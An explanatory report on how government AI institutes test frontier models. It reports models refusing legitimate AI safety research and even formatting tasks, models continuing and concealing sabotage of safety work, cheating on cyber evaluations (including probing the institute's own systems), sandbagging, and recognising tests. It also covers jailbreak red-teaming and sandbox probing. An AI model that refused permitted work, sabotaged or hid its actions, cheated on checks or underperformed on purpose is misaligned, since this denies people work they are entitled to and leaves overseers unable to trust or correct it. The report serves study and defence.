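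The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single earlier model is left out. The human completion times are a bigger weakness, because UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on their estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have attempted those.

The best models have also nearly reached the limit of what these tests can measure. Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the tests cannot measure the task length at which these models would start to fail. The models did this well even though UK AISI limits the computing power for each task, partly to keep the time horizons measurable.

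Other researchers have found similar rates. UK AISI used METR's results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024. Lyptus Research tested ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for cyber attacks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The similar results are strong evidence of rapid progress but weaker evidence of the exact rate, because all three estimates treat the time a human needs as a measure of how hard a task is for a model. UK AISI points out that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

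A trend like this makes test results go out of date quickly. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, the best models will handle tasks about 2.4 times as long after six months. The tests themselves also become outdated. UK AISI responded to the spring results by planning ranges with better defences, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's hardened range.

### Testing how a model behaves

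A model that can attack a network might never do so unless asked. To find out whether it would, testers need an alignment test, which measures what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* (2025) calls such testing a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring ability.

Alignment testing is difficult largely because testers cannot ask for the behaviour they are looking for. In a capability evaluation, they can tell the model to break into a network, for example, and help it as much as they can. In an alignment test, a model that sabotages its work because testers told it to is only following instructions, so they have to give it an opportunity to misbehave and see whether it does. They also have to make the situation convincing, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test.

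UK AISI has concentrated on the danger that a model working inside an AI company might sabotage AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which three Claude models and GPT-5 each played a research assistant at an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the human user and simulated the computer system's responses.

The researchers varied the purpose of the work, the method, whether the work would change the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone. In one kind of scenario, the model had to help make an AI system less prone to preserve itself. A model whose goals conflicted with this task could secretly do it badly, for example by preparing poor training data.

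An automated grader flagged a few cases of possible sabotage. When researchers read a sample of these, every one was a false alarm, usually because the model had given a reasonable explanation for doing something less effectively. They found no sabotage by any of the four models. The result is weaker for GPT-5, because they could not read its reasoning as they could with the Claude models.

They did find that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help with safety research, saying for instance that a model's wish to preserve itself could be valid. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to tidy the formatting of some scenario descriptions for the study. Refusal is less dangerous than sabotage because the user knows about it, but it would still be a serious nuisance for a company that relied on models for its safety research.

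In April 2026 UK AISI published *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, a larger round of tests with 297 scenarios. It covers pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Again, no model started to sabotage the research unprompted. The two newest models almost never refused.

This time the institute added a harder test. A different model began to sabotage a task. The testers stopped it partway through and gave the tested model the history as if it were its own. The tested model could then correct the problem or carry on.

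| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% |

When Mythos Preview continued, it often hid what it was doing. In 65% of those cases, its private reasoning was about sabotage while the work it presented looked innocent, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI does not know why Mythos Preview was so different.

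The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the findings a troubling pattern. UK AISI describes them as mixed, which seems to fit the evidence better. A model will rarely take over work that another has already sabotaged, though this could happen when several models share a project. UK AISI also doesn't know whether a model that continues sabotage is more likely to start it. In practice, a company should not assume that a second model will report what the first one did wrong.

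Finding no unprompted sabotage in tests is only partly reassuring. Suppose testers gave a model 300 realistic tasks, once each, and saw no sabotage. The true rate could still be as high as about 1%, and a company that gave the model 10,000 tasks a day might see 100 cases of sabotage among them. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by running more tasks, but that won't help if the model can distinguish tests from real tasks.

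The Claude models could often tell that they were being tested. When Souly and colleagues ran ordinary coding tasks from their own institute's records in the simulated company, the best model could tell the simulation from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the simulation was fairly convincing. But the models could reliably pick out the sabotage scenarios, because the tasks were unusually sensitive. When the models could reason first, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned without prompting that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%.

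Models that mentioned a test did not necessarily behave differently because of it, and many went on to treat the task as real. Still, a model that sabotaged research only when it was confident nobody would catch it could pass all of these tests. Souly and colleagues suggest that, in the short term, testers could try much harder to provoke bad behaviour while keeping the scenarios realistic. These aims conflict somewhat, because a scenario that gives a model a strong reason to misbehave may also look more like a test.

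## Checking whether the results can be trusted

A model may fail a test because it ran out of computing budget, even if it has the ability being tested. It may also pass by finding the answer somewhere off limits instead of solving the task, or behave differently because it recognises the test. UK AISI published evidence on all of these problems in 2025 and 2026, and some of it casts doubt on the institute's own earlier figures.

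### Computing budgets

An agent uses tokens as it reads, reasons and acts, and testers normally stop it at a fixed token limit to keep tests affordable. Until late 2025 the limit rarely changed the results, because models tended to get stuck early and waste any extra tokens.

UK AISI and the AI security company Irregular then tried much larger token budgets on their own private cyber tasks. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that recent models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. The models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

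Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. UK AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase takes about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds roughly 5.4 points. At the same rate, reaching 50% would take another 3.7 doublings, to about 650 million tokens per attempt.

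At the 50 million limit, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which an institute with UK AISI's budget can easily afford. The cost grows quickly if testers raise the limit or rerun older models for a fair comparison.

Irregular suggests choosing the token limit by cost per success. If ten attempts cost $100 and two succeed, each success costs $50. This figure is high when the limit is too low for the model to succeed, falls as the limit rises, and climbs again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. The lowest point is a good guide to what an attacker with little money might do. A government-backed attacker might pay more, so the lowest point is a poor guide to the most a model can do.

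UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* later showed that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' estimated time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. In the spring, the longest task in the set took an expert about 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is probably beyond what the tasks can measure directly.

The time horizon changes with the token limit because longer tasks need more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed the cyber range The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

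The token limit also affects how fast progress appears to be, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend 60% steeper would shorten the institute's earlier estimate of the doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. This is only an illustration, because the earlier estimate covers a longer period.

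Larger budgets don't help everywhere. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares the usual limits on public tests with much larger ones:

| Test | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
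| TerminalBench | Software tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Testers already allowed large computing budgets on the two software tests, so there was little left to gain. That does not explain HealthBench, where scores barely moved even when the budget rose more than 600-fold. UK AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and it cannot check a medical answer that way. The gains in mathematics varied widely between models and came from only 12 problems.

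Testers can plot the score against the budget to see whether a larger budget would raise it. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a minimum. If it has levelled off, reporting a single figure is reasonable, as a research note from METR (2026) also suggests. Even then, better tools or a different method might raise the score. UK AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and is trying to predict the results of high-budget runs from low-budget ones.

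### Cheating

UK AISI says a model cheats when it takes a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The term doesn't imply intent to deceive. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The analysis covered five models, which CyberScoop lists as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Each tried to cheat in some of its runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

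The tests were capture-the-flag challenges. Some models searched the internet for the solution, attacked machines that were not part of the task, or probed the testing software for the answer. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes one case in which staff had accidentally set up an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

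UK AISI used another model to look for cheating in the full record of each run. Staff checked this monitor against examples found by hand, but it may still have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that the way a developer trains a model matters more than its ability.

Simpler ways of detecting cheating worked poorly. When staff asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Before UK AISI publishes a capability result, its staff read the records by hand, and the institute knows of no published score that cheating has inflated. That is reassuring about crude cheating, but the institute's figures would not reveal cheating that both the monitor and the staff had missed. CAISI also found agents cheating and built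 a tool to search the records of its past tests.

Once testers find cheating, they have to decide how to count it. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers discard those four attempts.

METR (2026) faced this choice with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR estimated the length of software task that the model could complete half the time:

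| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data on several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is still the most sensible default, because a model that cheats has not shown the ability being tested. However, this can understate the ability of a model that would have solved the task honestly if no shortcut had been available. In a cyber test, the shortcut may itself require skilled hacking. A government worried about attacks would want to know about that skill even if the attempt counts as a failure.

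METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models in software and research tasks. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than METR's own measurement would have been.

Testers can reduce cheating by models if they remove shortcuts and make the rules clearer. METR believes the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat. After making these changes, testers have to rerun the test, and they may not have time to do so before a release.

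### Recognising a test and underperforming on purpose

A model may recognise a test from the task itself, as the Claude models did with UK AISI's sabotage scenarios. An agent can also find clues that it is being tested in the computer system it runs on. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, published in April 2026, describes an experiment with an open-source agent called OpenClaw. Staff put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there.

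OpenClaw identified UK AISI by name, worked out an employee's full name, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. It also concluded that it was being tested. After each round, staff tried to close the gaps that exposed this information, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to get it.

The experiment shows that the clues were there for an agent that looked, but not that agents investigate their surroundings unprompted, because this agent was following instructions. Removing every identifying detail may not help, because an unusually empty environment also looks like a test. Making the environment resemble a real workplace is probably more promising, though it takes more work.

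Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters most in alignment tests. In capability evaluations, the main worry is "sandbagging", where a model deliberately performs worse than it can. A developer or government could then wrongly conclude that a dangerous model was harmless.

In 2025 UK AISI tested whether testers could tell when a model was deliberately underperforming. One team trained five models, some to underperform in certain tests and others as harmless decoys. A second team tried to work out which were which, but classified only one of the five correctly, according to a summary by two of the researchers, Jordan and Joseph.

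UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* compares ten detection methods. Reading the models' outputs and questioning the models directly had very little success. Examining their internal activity worked better but also produced false alarms. Training a model further on correct answers from the test worked best, and a single example restored full performance in every case.

Further training is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because it also improved the scores of models that weren't sandbagging. Testers could therefore measure a model's real ability without knowing whether it had been hiding that ability. They would still want to know, since a model that hides its abilities may deceive people in other ways. The method requires tasks with clear right answers and permission to train the model, which outside testers often don't get.

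Five models and one team of testers are too few to give a reliable detection rate. The models underperformed because researchers had trained them to, so the exercise is not evidence that any frontier model sandbags. A model that decided to sandbag by itself might have to reason about when and how, which could make it easier to catch.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. But better training could also explain the change. METR thinks ordinary pre-deployment tests can't show which explanation is right, because they don't give testers deep enough access to the developer's internal systems.

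In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) goes further, arguing that disclosure loses its value when an AI system can game its own evaluation, even with full access to the model's parameters and training records. The sandbagging exercise gives some reason to doubt this, at least for tests with clear answers, because access to training let the testers recover the hidden ability.

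### Why two institutes can get different results

Two institutes can test the same model and get different scores without either making a mistake. They may have used different versions of the model, different computing budgets or different ways of counting cheating. Smaller choices also affect scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models revise their answers raised scores by 9.3 percentage points when they got no feedback and by 25.2 points when testers told them whether each answer was right.

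Whether to give that feedback depends on what the test is meant to predict. A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, so feedback is realistic in a cyber test. Someone asking a model a difficult scientific question may have no easy way to check the answer, so a score that counts any correct answer among many attempts would overstate how useful the model is. When UK AISI's researchers looked at runs without feedback and counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests.

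The International Network has tried to narrow these differences through joint exercises. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes one led by the UK, Singapore and Japan. Members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security threats, mainly to develop shared ways of testing agents. The British and American pre-deployment tests of 2024 had a different aim.

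In February 2026 the Network published eight areas of agreement. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, check the quality of their results and report how uncertain those results are. They also agreed that tests should cover different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* presents these as practices for automated evaluations.

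Two institutes could follow all of this advice and still get different scores. One might allow 2.5 million tokens and the other 50 million, as long as both reported their limits. The agreement only makes it easier to see why results differ.

The Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, issued more specific guidance in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises evaluators always to apply the same scoring rules when they compare models. Prompts and settings are harder to standardise. A prompt that suits one model may confuse another, so testers who want to know the most each model can do may have to write different prompts and record every change. The guidance also advises checking automated grading against human judgments on a representative sample.

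The guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out safeguard tests, studies with volunteers and tests of how models tend to behave. It also leaves out the interpretation of results and the problems specific to testing agents, two areas where much of the disagreement over cheating and computing budgets arises. The AI Security Institute said members planned to turn to agents next.

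The February statement also left open whether every evaluation should start from a risk model, how to set priorities, what to publish, how flexible reporting templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model. Individual institutes have since suggested answers. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests. Singapore's institute has published advice on testing whole systems in realistic conditions. These papers are useful guides, but each comes from a single member and does not bind the others.

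### Which limits affect governments most

Some of these problems would remain even if an institute had unlimited time and full access. No tester can try every prompt or tool that a future user might think of, and nobody has a reliable way to detect sandbagging. CAISI says that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measure, let alone show that the measurement is valid. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by OECD.AI, describes a growing international consensus that today's evaluations fall short. Developers face all of these difficulties when they test their own models.

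Time is a bigger problem for outside testers. UK AISI's researchers allowed up to 90 minutes for a single response from a model, and one attempt at a long task can involve many responses. A test with a large budget may therefore be affordable but take longer than the few days available. Checking for cheating adds more work at the end. UK AISI warns that faster releases may leave outside testers too little time for the checks needed for a high-confidence result. A developer can start testing during training and continue after release.

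Restricted access also limits which models an analysis can cover. UK AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to exclude both from its analysis of how models reasoned about cheating. It did have raw reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that the same developer could provide more access when it chose to. The restriction therefore came from the access agreement rather than from a scientific obstacle.

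Private evaluators such as METR face many of the same restrictions, but secrecy is more of a problem for governments. The Network wants evaluations to be repeatable in principle, but outsiders cannot repeat a classified test. Other institutes with the right security clearance could check some of this work, which is a good reason for close allies to run sensitive tests jointly.

### Why the tests cannot certify a model as safe

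In October 2024, UK AISI judged that the science was not mature enough for anyone to certify a system as safe. It could not claim that its tests revealed a model's full ability, and a model could become more capable after testing if someone found a better way to prompt it or connected it to new tools.

Testers can now often tell that a score understates a model's ability because the score is still rising as the budget grows. They also have better tools for finding cheating. If a weak model's scores stay flat as the budget grows, testers can make a fairly strong case that it lacks the ability being tested.

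Certification looks no closer for the most capable models. In UK AISI's study, all ten models' scores on narrow cyber tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens, so the tests had not found the models' limits. As prices fall, an attack that is too expensive on the day of the test may also become affordable a year later. Evidence that models cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested has given testers new reasons to doubt that a model will behave the same way in use. The institutes have not agreed whether every evaluation needs a risk model, which would make it hard to agree on what a certificate should cover.

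An institute could instead certify a narrower claim, for example that a model failed a set of tasks within a stated budget. The certificate would be accurate and useful to specialists, but a company could still advertise it as proof of safety.

UK AISI has also explored "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024 it published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber abilities. By 2026 the strongest models could complete entire simulated attacks, so their developers could no longer honestly make that argument. Better testing would not change this, because the models have the ability. A safety case for releasing them has to depend on who can use them and how well their safeguards work.

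## Testing and strengthening safeguards with the developer

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations, but Mythos shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.1, which is generally available. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, explains that Fable blocks some sensitive cyber security and biology work that Mythos lets vetted researchers do. The public product therefore has the restricted abilities, and someone who got past its safeguards could probably use much of what Anthropic meant to withhold.

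An institute acts most as a partner when it tests safeguards. These tests find specific gaps, which the developer can sometimes close within days, and the testers can then check the fix. After a capability evaluation, the developer may be able to do little except retrain the model or limit who can use it. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work as a way to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers make their systems more secure. From the start of the American agreements in 2024, US AISI and UK AISI planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI this kind of feedback.

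Testers mostly look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. Someone making a weapon would probably need help with many steps, so a trick that works on only one question wouldn't be enough. A universal jailbreak would let them ask about each step.

### The cycle of attack and repair

The institute and the developer start by agreeing which misuse the safeguards must stop. A company's usage policy may simply ban cyber attacks, but testers need something more exact, such as a list of requests the model must refuse and criteria for deciding whether a reply is harmful. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests when UK AISI tested the model in 2026. Using the developer's list makes it clear what counts as a failure, but the test can miss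 dangers the developer has not thought of.

The institute and the developer also need to agree on what the model should still answer. A chatbot that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. Outside advisers told OpenAI that help with many kinds of authorised security research should remain available, such as looking for flaws in software that the researcher owns.

The developer then explains how the safeguards work. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 itself to refuse some cyber requests. A fast classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, also checks whether a conversation is about cybersecurity. If it is, a second model decides whether the reply is too dangerous to show. OpenAI can review accounts that repeatedly trigger these checks, and suspend or ban them. Testers who know about these layers can attack each one separately before they try to get past all of them at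 once.

When an attack works, the testers report it privately, because a public report could show criminals the gap before the developer closes it. The developer reproduces the attack, works out why it succeeded and changes the safeguards. The testers then try the original attack again, along with variations, since a repair may block only the exact version they reported. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the company's part of the cycle as "reproduce, mitigate and retest".

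### What inside knowledge is worth

Anthropic gave the British and American testers the scores its classifiers assigned to each attempted attack, so they could see how close a blocked attempt had come to succeeding. An ordinary attacker usually learns only whether an attempt worked. Anthropic also gave the testers early versions of its filters and a record of known weaknesses, which let them spend their time looking for new ones.

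Anthropic supplied models with every level of protection, from none to the full set. Testers can judge a jailbreak by comparing the jailbroken model's answers with those of the unprotected model. If the jailbroken model's answers are much worse, the attack has bypassed the safeguards but also reduced the model's ability.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists similar access for UK AISI, including to the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that testers could improve their attacks instead of repeatedly replacing accounts.

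Providing this access takes developer staff time. OpenAI's engineers built special configurations for UK AISI and met its testers about once a week. At critical times, Anthropic was in touch with its government partners every day.

This access also creates a security risk. An attacker could use stolen safeguard designs and records of known weaknesses to bypass the product's safeguards, or avoid them entirely by stealing access to an unprotected model. An institute therefore has to guard the information and the model access about as carefully as the developer does.

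Inside knowledge makes testing faster but the results harder to apply to real attackers. OpenAI says some of the failures UK AISI found would have been much harder to reach for a malicious user without the institute's access and expertise. Such tests help find gaps early, but they give a poor estimate of how long a real attacker would need to find the same gaps.

### What the institutes found in 2025

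On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes:

| Collaboration | Weaknesses found | Changes | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and OpenAI, on ChatGPT Agent | Two new security flaws | OpenAI fixed the attacks | Within one business day |
| UK AISI and OpenAI, on biological safeguards | More than a dozen detailed reports | Product fixes, better enforcement, further training of classifiers | Not given |
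| CAISI and UK AISI with Anthropic, on classifiers | Five examples; no total | Patches, better detection and one redesign | Not given |

ChatGPT Agent can browse websites and use a computer on its user's behalf. CAISI at first thought other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. Its team then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the complete attack worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they were logged in.

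The team needed to understand both traditional hacking and AI models to find this attack. It had early access to ChatGPT Agent but red-teamed the released product. Real attackers could therefore have exploited the flaws before OpenAI fixed them, although OpenAI does not report that anyone did.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Tests of the whole product were especially useful because they revealed configuration faults that let harmful material in or out without triggering the moderation system. A test of the filters alone might have missed these faults, because the material never reached a filter that could block it.

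OpenAI says it sorted the reports by urgency. It describes several kinds of repair but doesn't say how many were complete by GPT-5's launch.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably notice a malicious user's attempts and eventually ban the account. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from UK AISI's work, because OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards.

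Anthropic's examples of attacks include misleading instructions, disguised requests and harmful material scattered through innocent text. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. In one case, Anthropic decided a patch would not be enough and redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

Both companies concluded that a long collaboration uncovers more weaknesses than a single test before release. Anthropic also recommends combining the institutes' testing with public bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding complex weaknesses that take deep technical knowledge to detect.

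The companies chose what to publish and had reason to present the partnerships favourably. Their descriptions of particular failures are more convincing than their general praise, because it is embarrassing to admit that outsiders found serious flaws in a product. The accounts are good evidence that the institutes found real weaknesses, but much weaker evidence of how quickly developers usually repair them, since only the CAISI account says how long the repair took.

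### How long a universal jailbreak takes

One way to measure how strong safeguards are is to time how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two unnamed models released six months apart. The institute's testers got past the older model's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, but needed more than seven hours for the newer model's.

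The increase is large, but it comes from only one test of each model. The older model was vulnerable to an attack that was already public, so the testers only had to find and apply it, but they had to invent an attack for the newer model. The seven hours therefore measure how hard it was to be the first to break the newer model. Other people could use the attack much more quickly if someone published it before the developer repaired the gap.

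UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by December 2025. The times varied widely:

| Comparison | Weaker safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies' models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 10 times as long |
| One model, two kinds of misuse | 10 minutes (non-biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Open-weight and well-defended closed models | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

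A developer can block dangerous requests in biology more easily than in some other subjects, because fewer harmless requests resemble them. Open-weight models are harder to protect, because users can disable the filters and need few resources to remove the trained refusals. One alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

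More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. UK AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The effort a company put into its safeguards seemed to matter much more. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, also attributes gains in safeguards to investment in engineering.

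In April 2026, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied. The earlier seven-hour test covered biology, so the shorter time here does not show that safeguards had weakened. In the 2025 report, testers needed 10 minutes to find a non-biological jailbreak. The longer time for GPT-5.5 suggests that strong protection was spreading beyond biology, although the two tests may have covered different kinds of misuse and different companies' models.

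OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not retest the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem. Other outside testers helped to confirm that the final version blocked the serious jailbreaks they had found earlier. Their work does not show how long a new attack would take.

For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. According to the vendor Penligent's summary of the system card, UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch. It developed some within hours, but with extensive inside access that ordinary users do not have.

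OpenAI reported a further improvement in September. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in the model's own refusals, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one method that works.

Attackers may need less expert time in future. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools become common, hours of expert work will be a less useful measure of a safeguard's strength, and testers will also have to report how much computing power an attack needs.

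Stronger safeguards can also block honest users. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and it lets users in ChatGPT and Codex retry blocked requests on a less capable model. The time needed to jailbreak a system does not show how often it refuses legitimate requests, so testers need to measure that too.

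Safeguards that experts can break may still be worth having. UK AISI argues that such safeguards can delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use that time to repair vulnerable systems and prepare for attacks. But the delay may be short, because open-weight models have recently matched the cyber abilities of closed models within four to seven months.

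### From a test result to an argument about risk

A jailbreak time does not show whether a model is safe enough to release. Seven hours might be enough to stop a bored teenager but not a determined terrorist. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, proposes five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop.
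2. Describe the safeguards. Some block harmful answers, some keep dangerous users out, and others keep the protections effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, such as red-teaming results, and use third parties to collect or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because attackers will develop new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

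UK AISI consulted developers when it wrote the principles. It also provides a template of questions for developers and recommends that they share the final justification with outside reviewers. These steps make it easier to compare developers' claims, but each developer must still decide how much risk to accept.

A safety case can turn this evidence into a written argument about a particular release. For the strongest models, developers need a safety case that rests on measures against misuse. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this a "control safety case".

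*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which UK AISI produced with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, gives one way to make that argument. Red-teaming provides an estimate of how much effort attackers would need to get past the safeguards. According to UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, developers can put this estimate into an "uplift model", along with capability evaluation results and assumptions about who might attack, to estimate how far the safeguards reduce real-world misuse.

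As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer decides that its model may add at most 0.02 serious attacks a year, or one every 50 years. It estimates that 100 people a year would try to use the model for such an attack. The model's help would raise each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, an increase of 0.9 percentage points. Without safeguards, the model would add 100 × 0.009 = 0.9 attacks a year.

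A red team finds that getting past the safeguards takes about 50 hours and several banned accounts. The developer estimates that only two of the 100 people would keep going that long. That gives 2 × 0.009 = 0.018 extra attacks a year, which is just below the limit. Later, someone publishes a jailbreak that takes only an hour, and the developer now expects 40 people to get through:

| Situation | People who get the model's help | Extra attacks per year |
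|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100 | 0.9 |
| Safeguards as tested | 2 | 0.018 |
| After the public jailbreak | 40 | 0.36 |

If the gap stayed open for a month, it would add 0.36 ÷ 12 = 0.03 expected attacks, which is more than the limit for a whole year. To stay within the limit, the developer would have to close it in about two days. The safety case therefore also has to cover how the developer would notice a new jailbreak and how quickly it could respond. The published example uses a reaction time of one month, an explicitly arbitrary placeholder for the time a real developer would need.

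The weakest number in this example is the estimate that two people would persist, because the red team measured how much work an attack takes but not how patient real attackers are. If three people persisted, the model would add 0.027 attacks a year and exceed the limit. Reviewers can use the calculation to see which guess to question, though it cannot make that guess reliable.

### The nuclear filter

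Some safeguards depend on knowledge that a company can't easily get. An AI developer can hire biologists and hackers, but it needs a government's help to judge which questions about nuclear weapons would reveal something dangerous. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA was red-teaming Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

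According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming its models in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of signs that could distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a security classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff, who turned it into a classifier.

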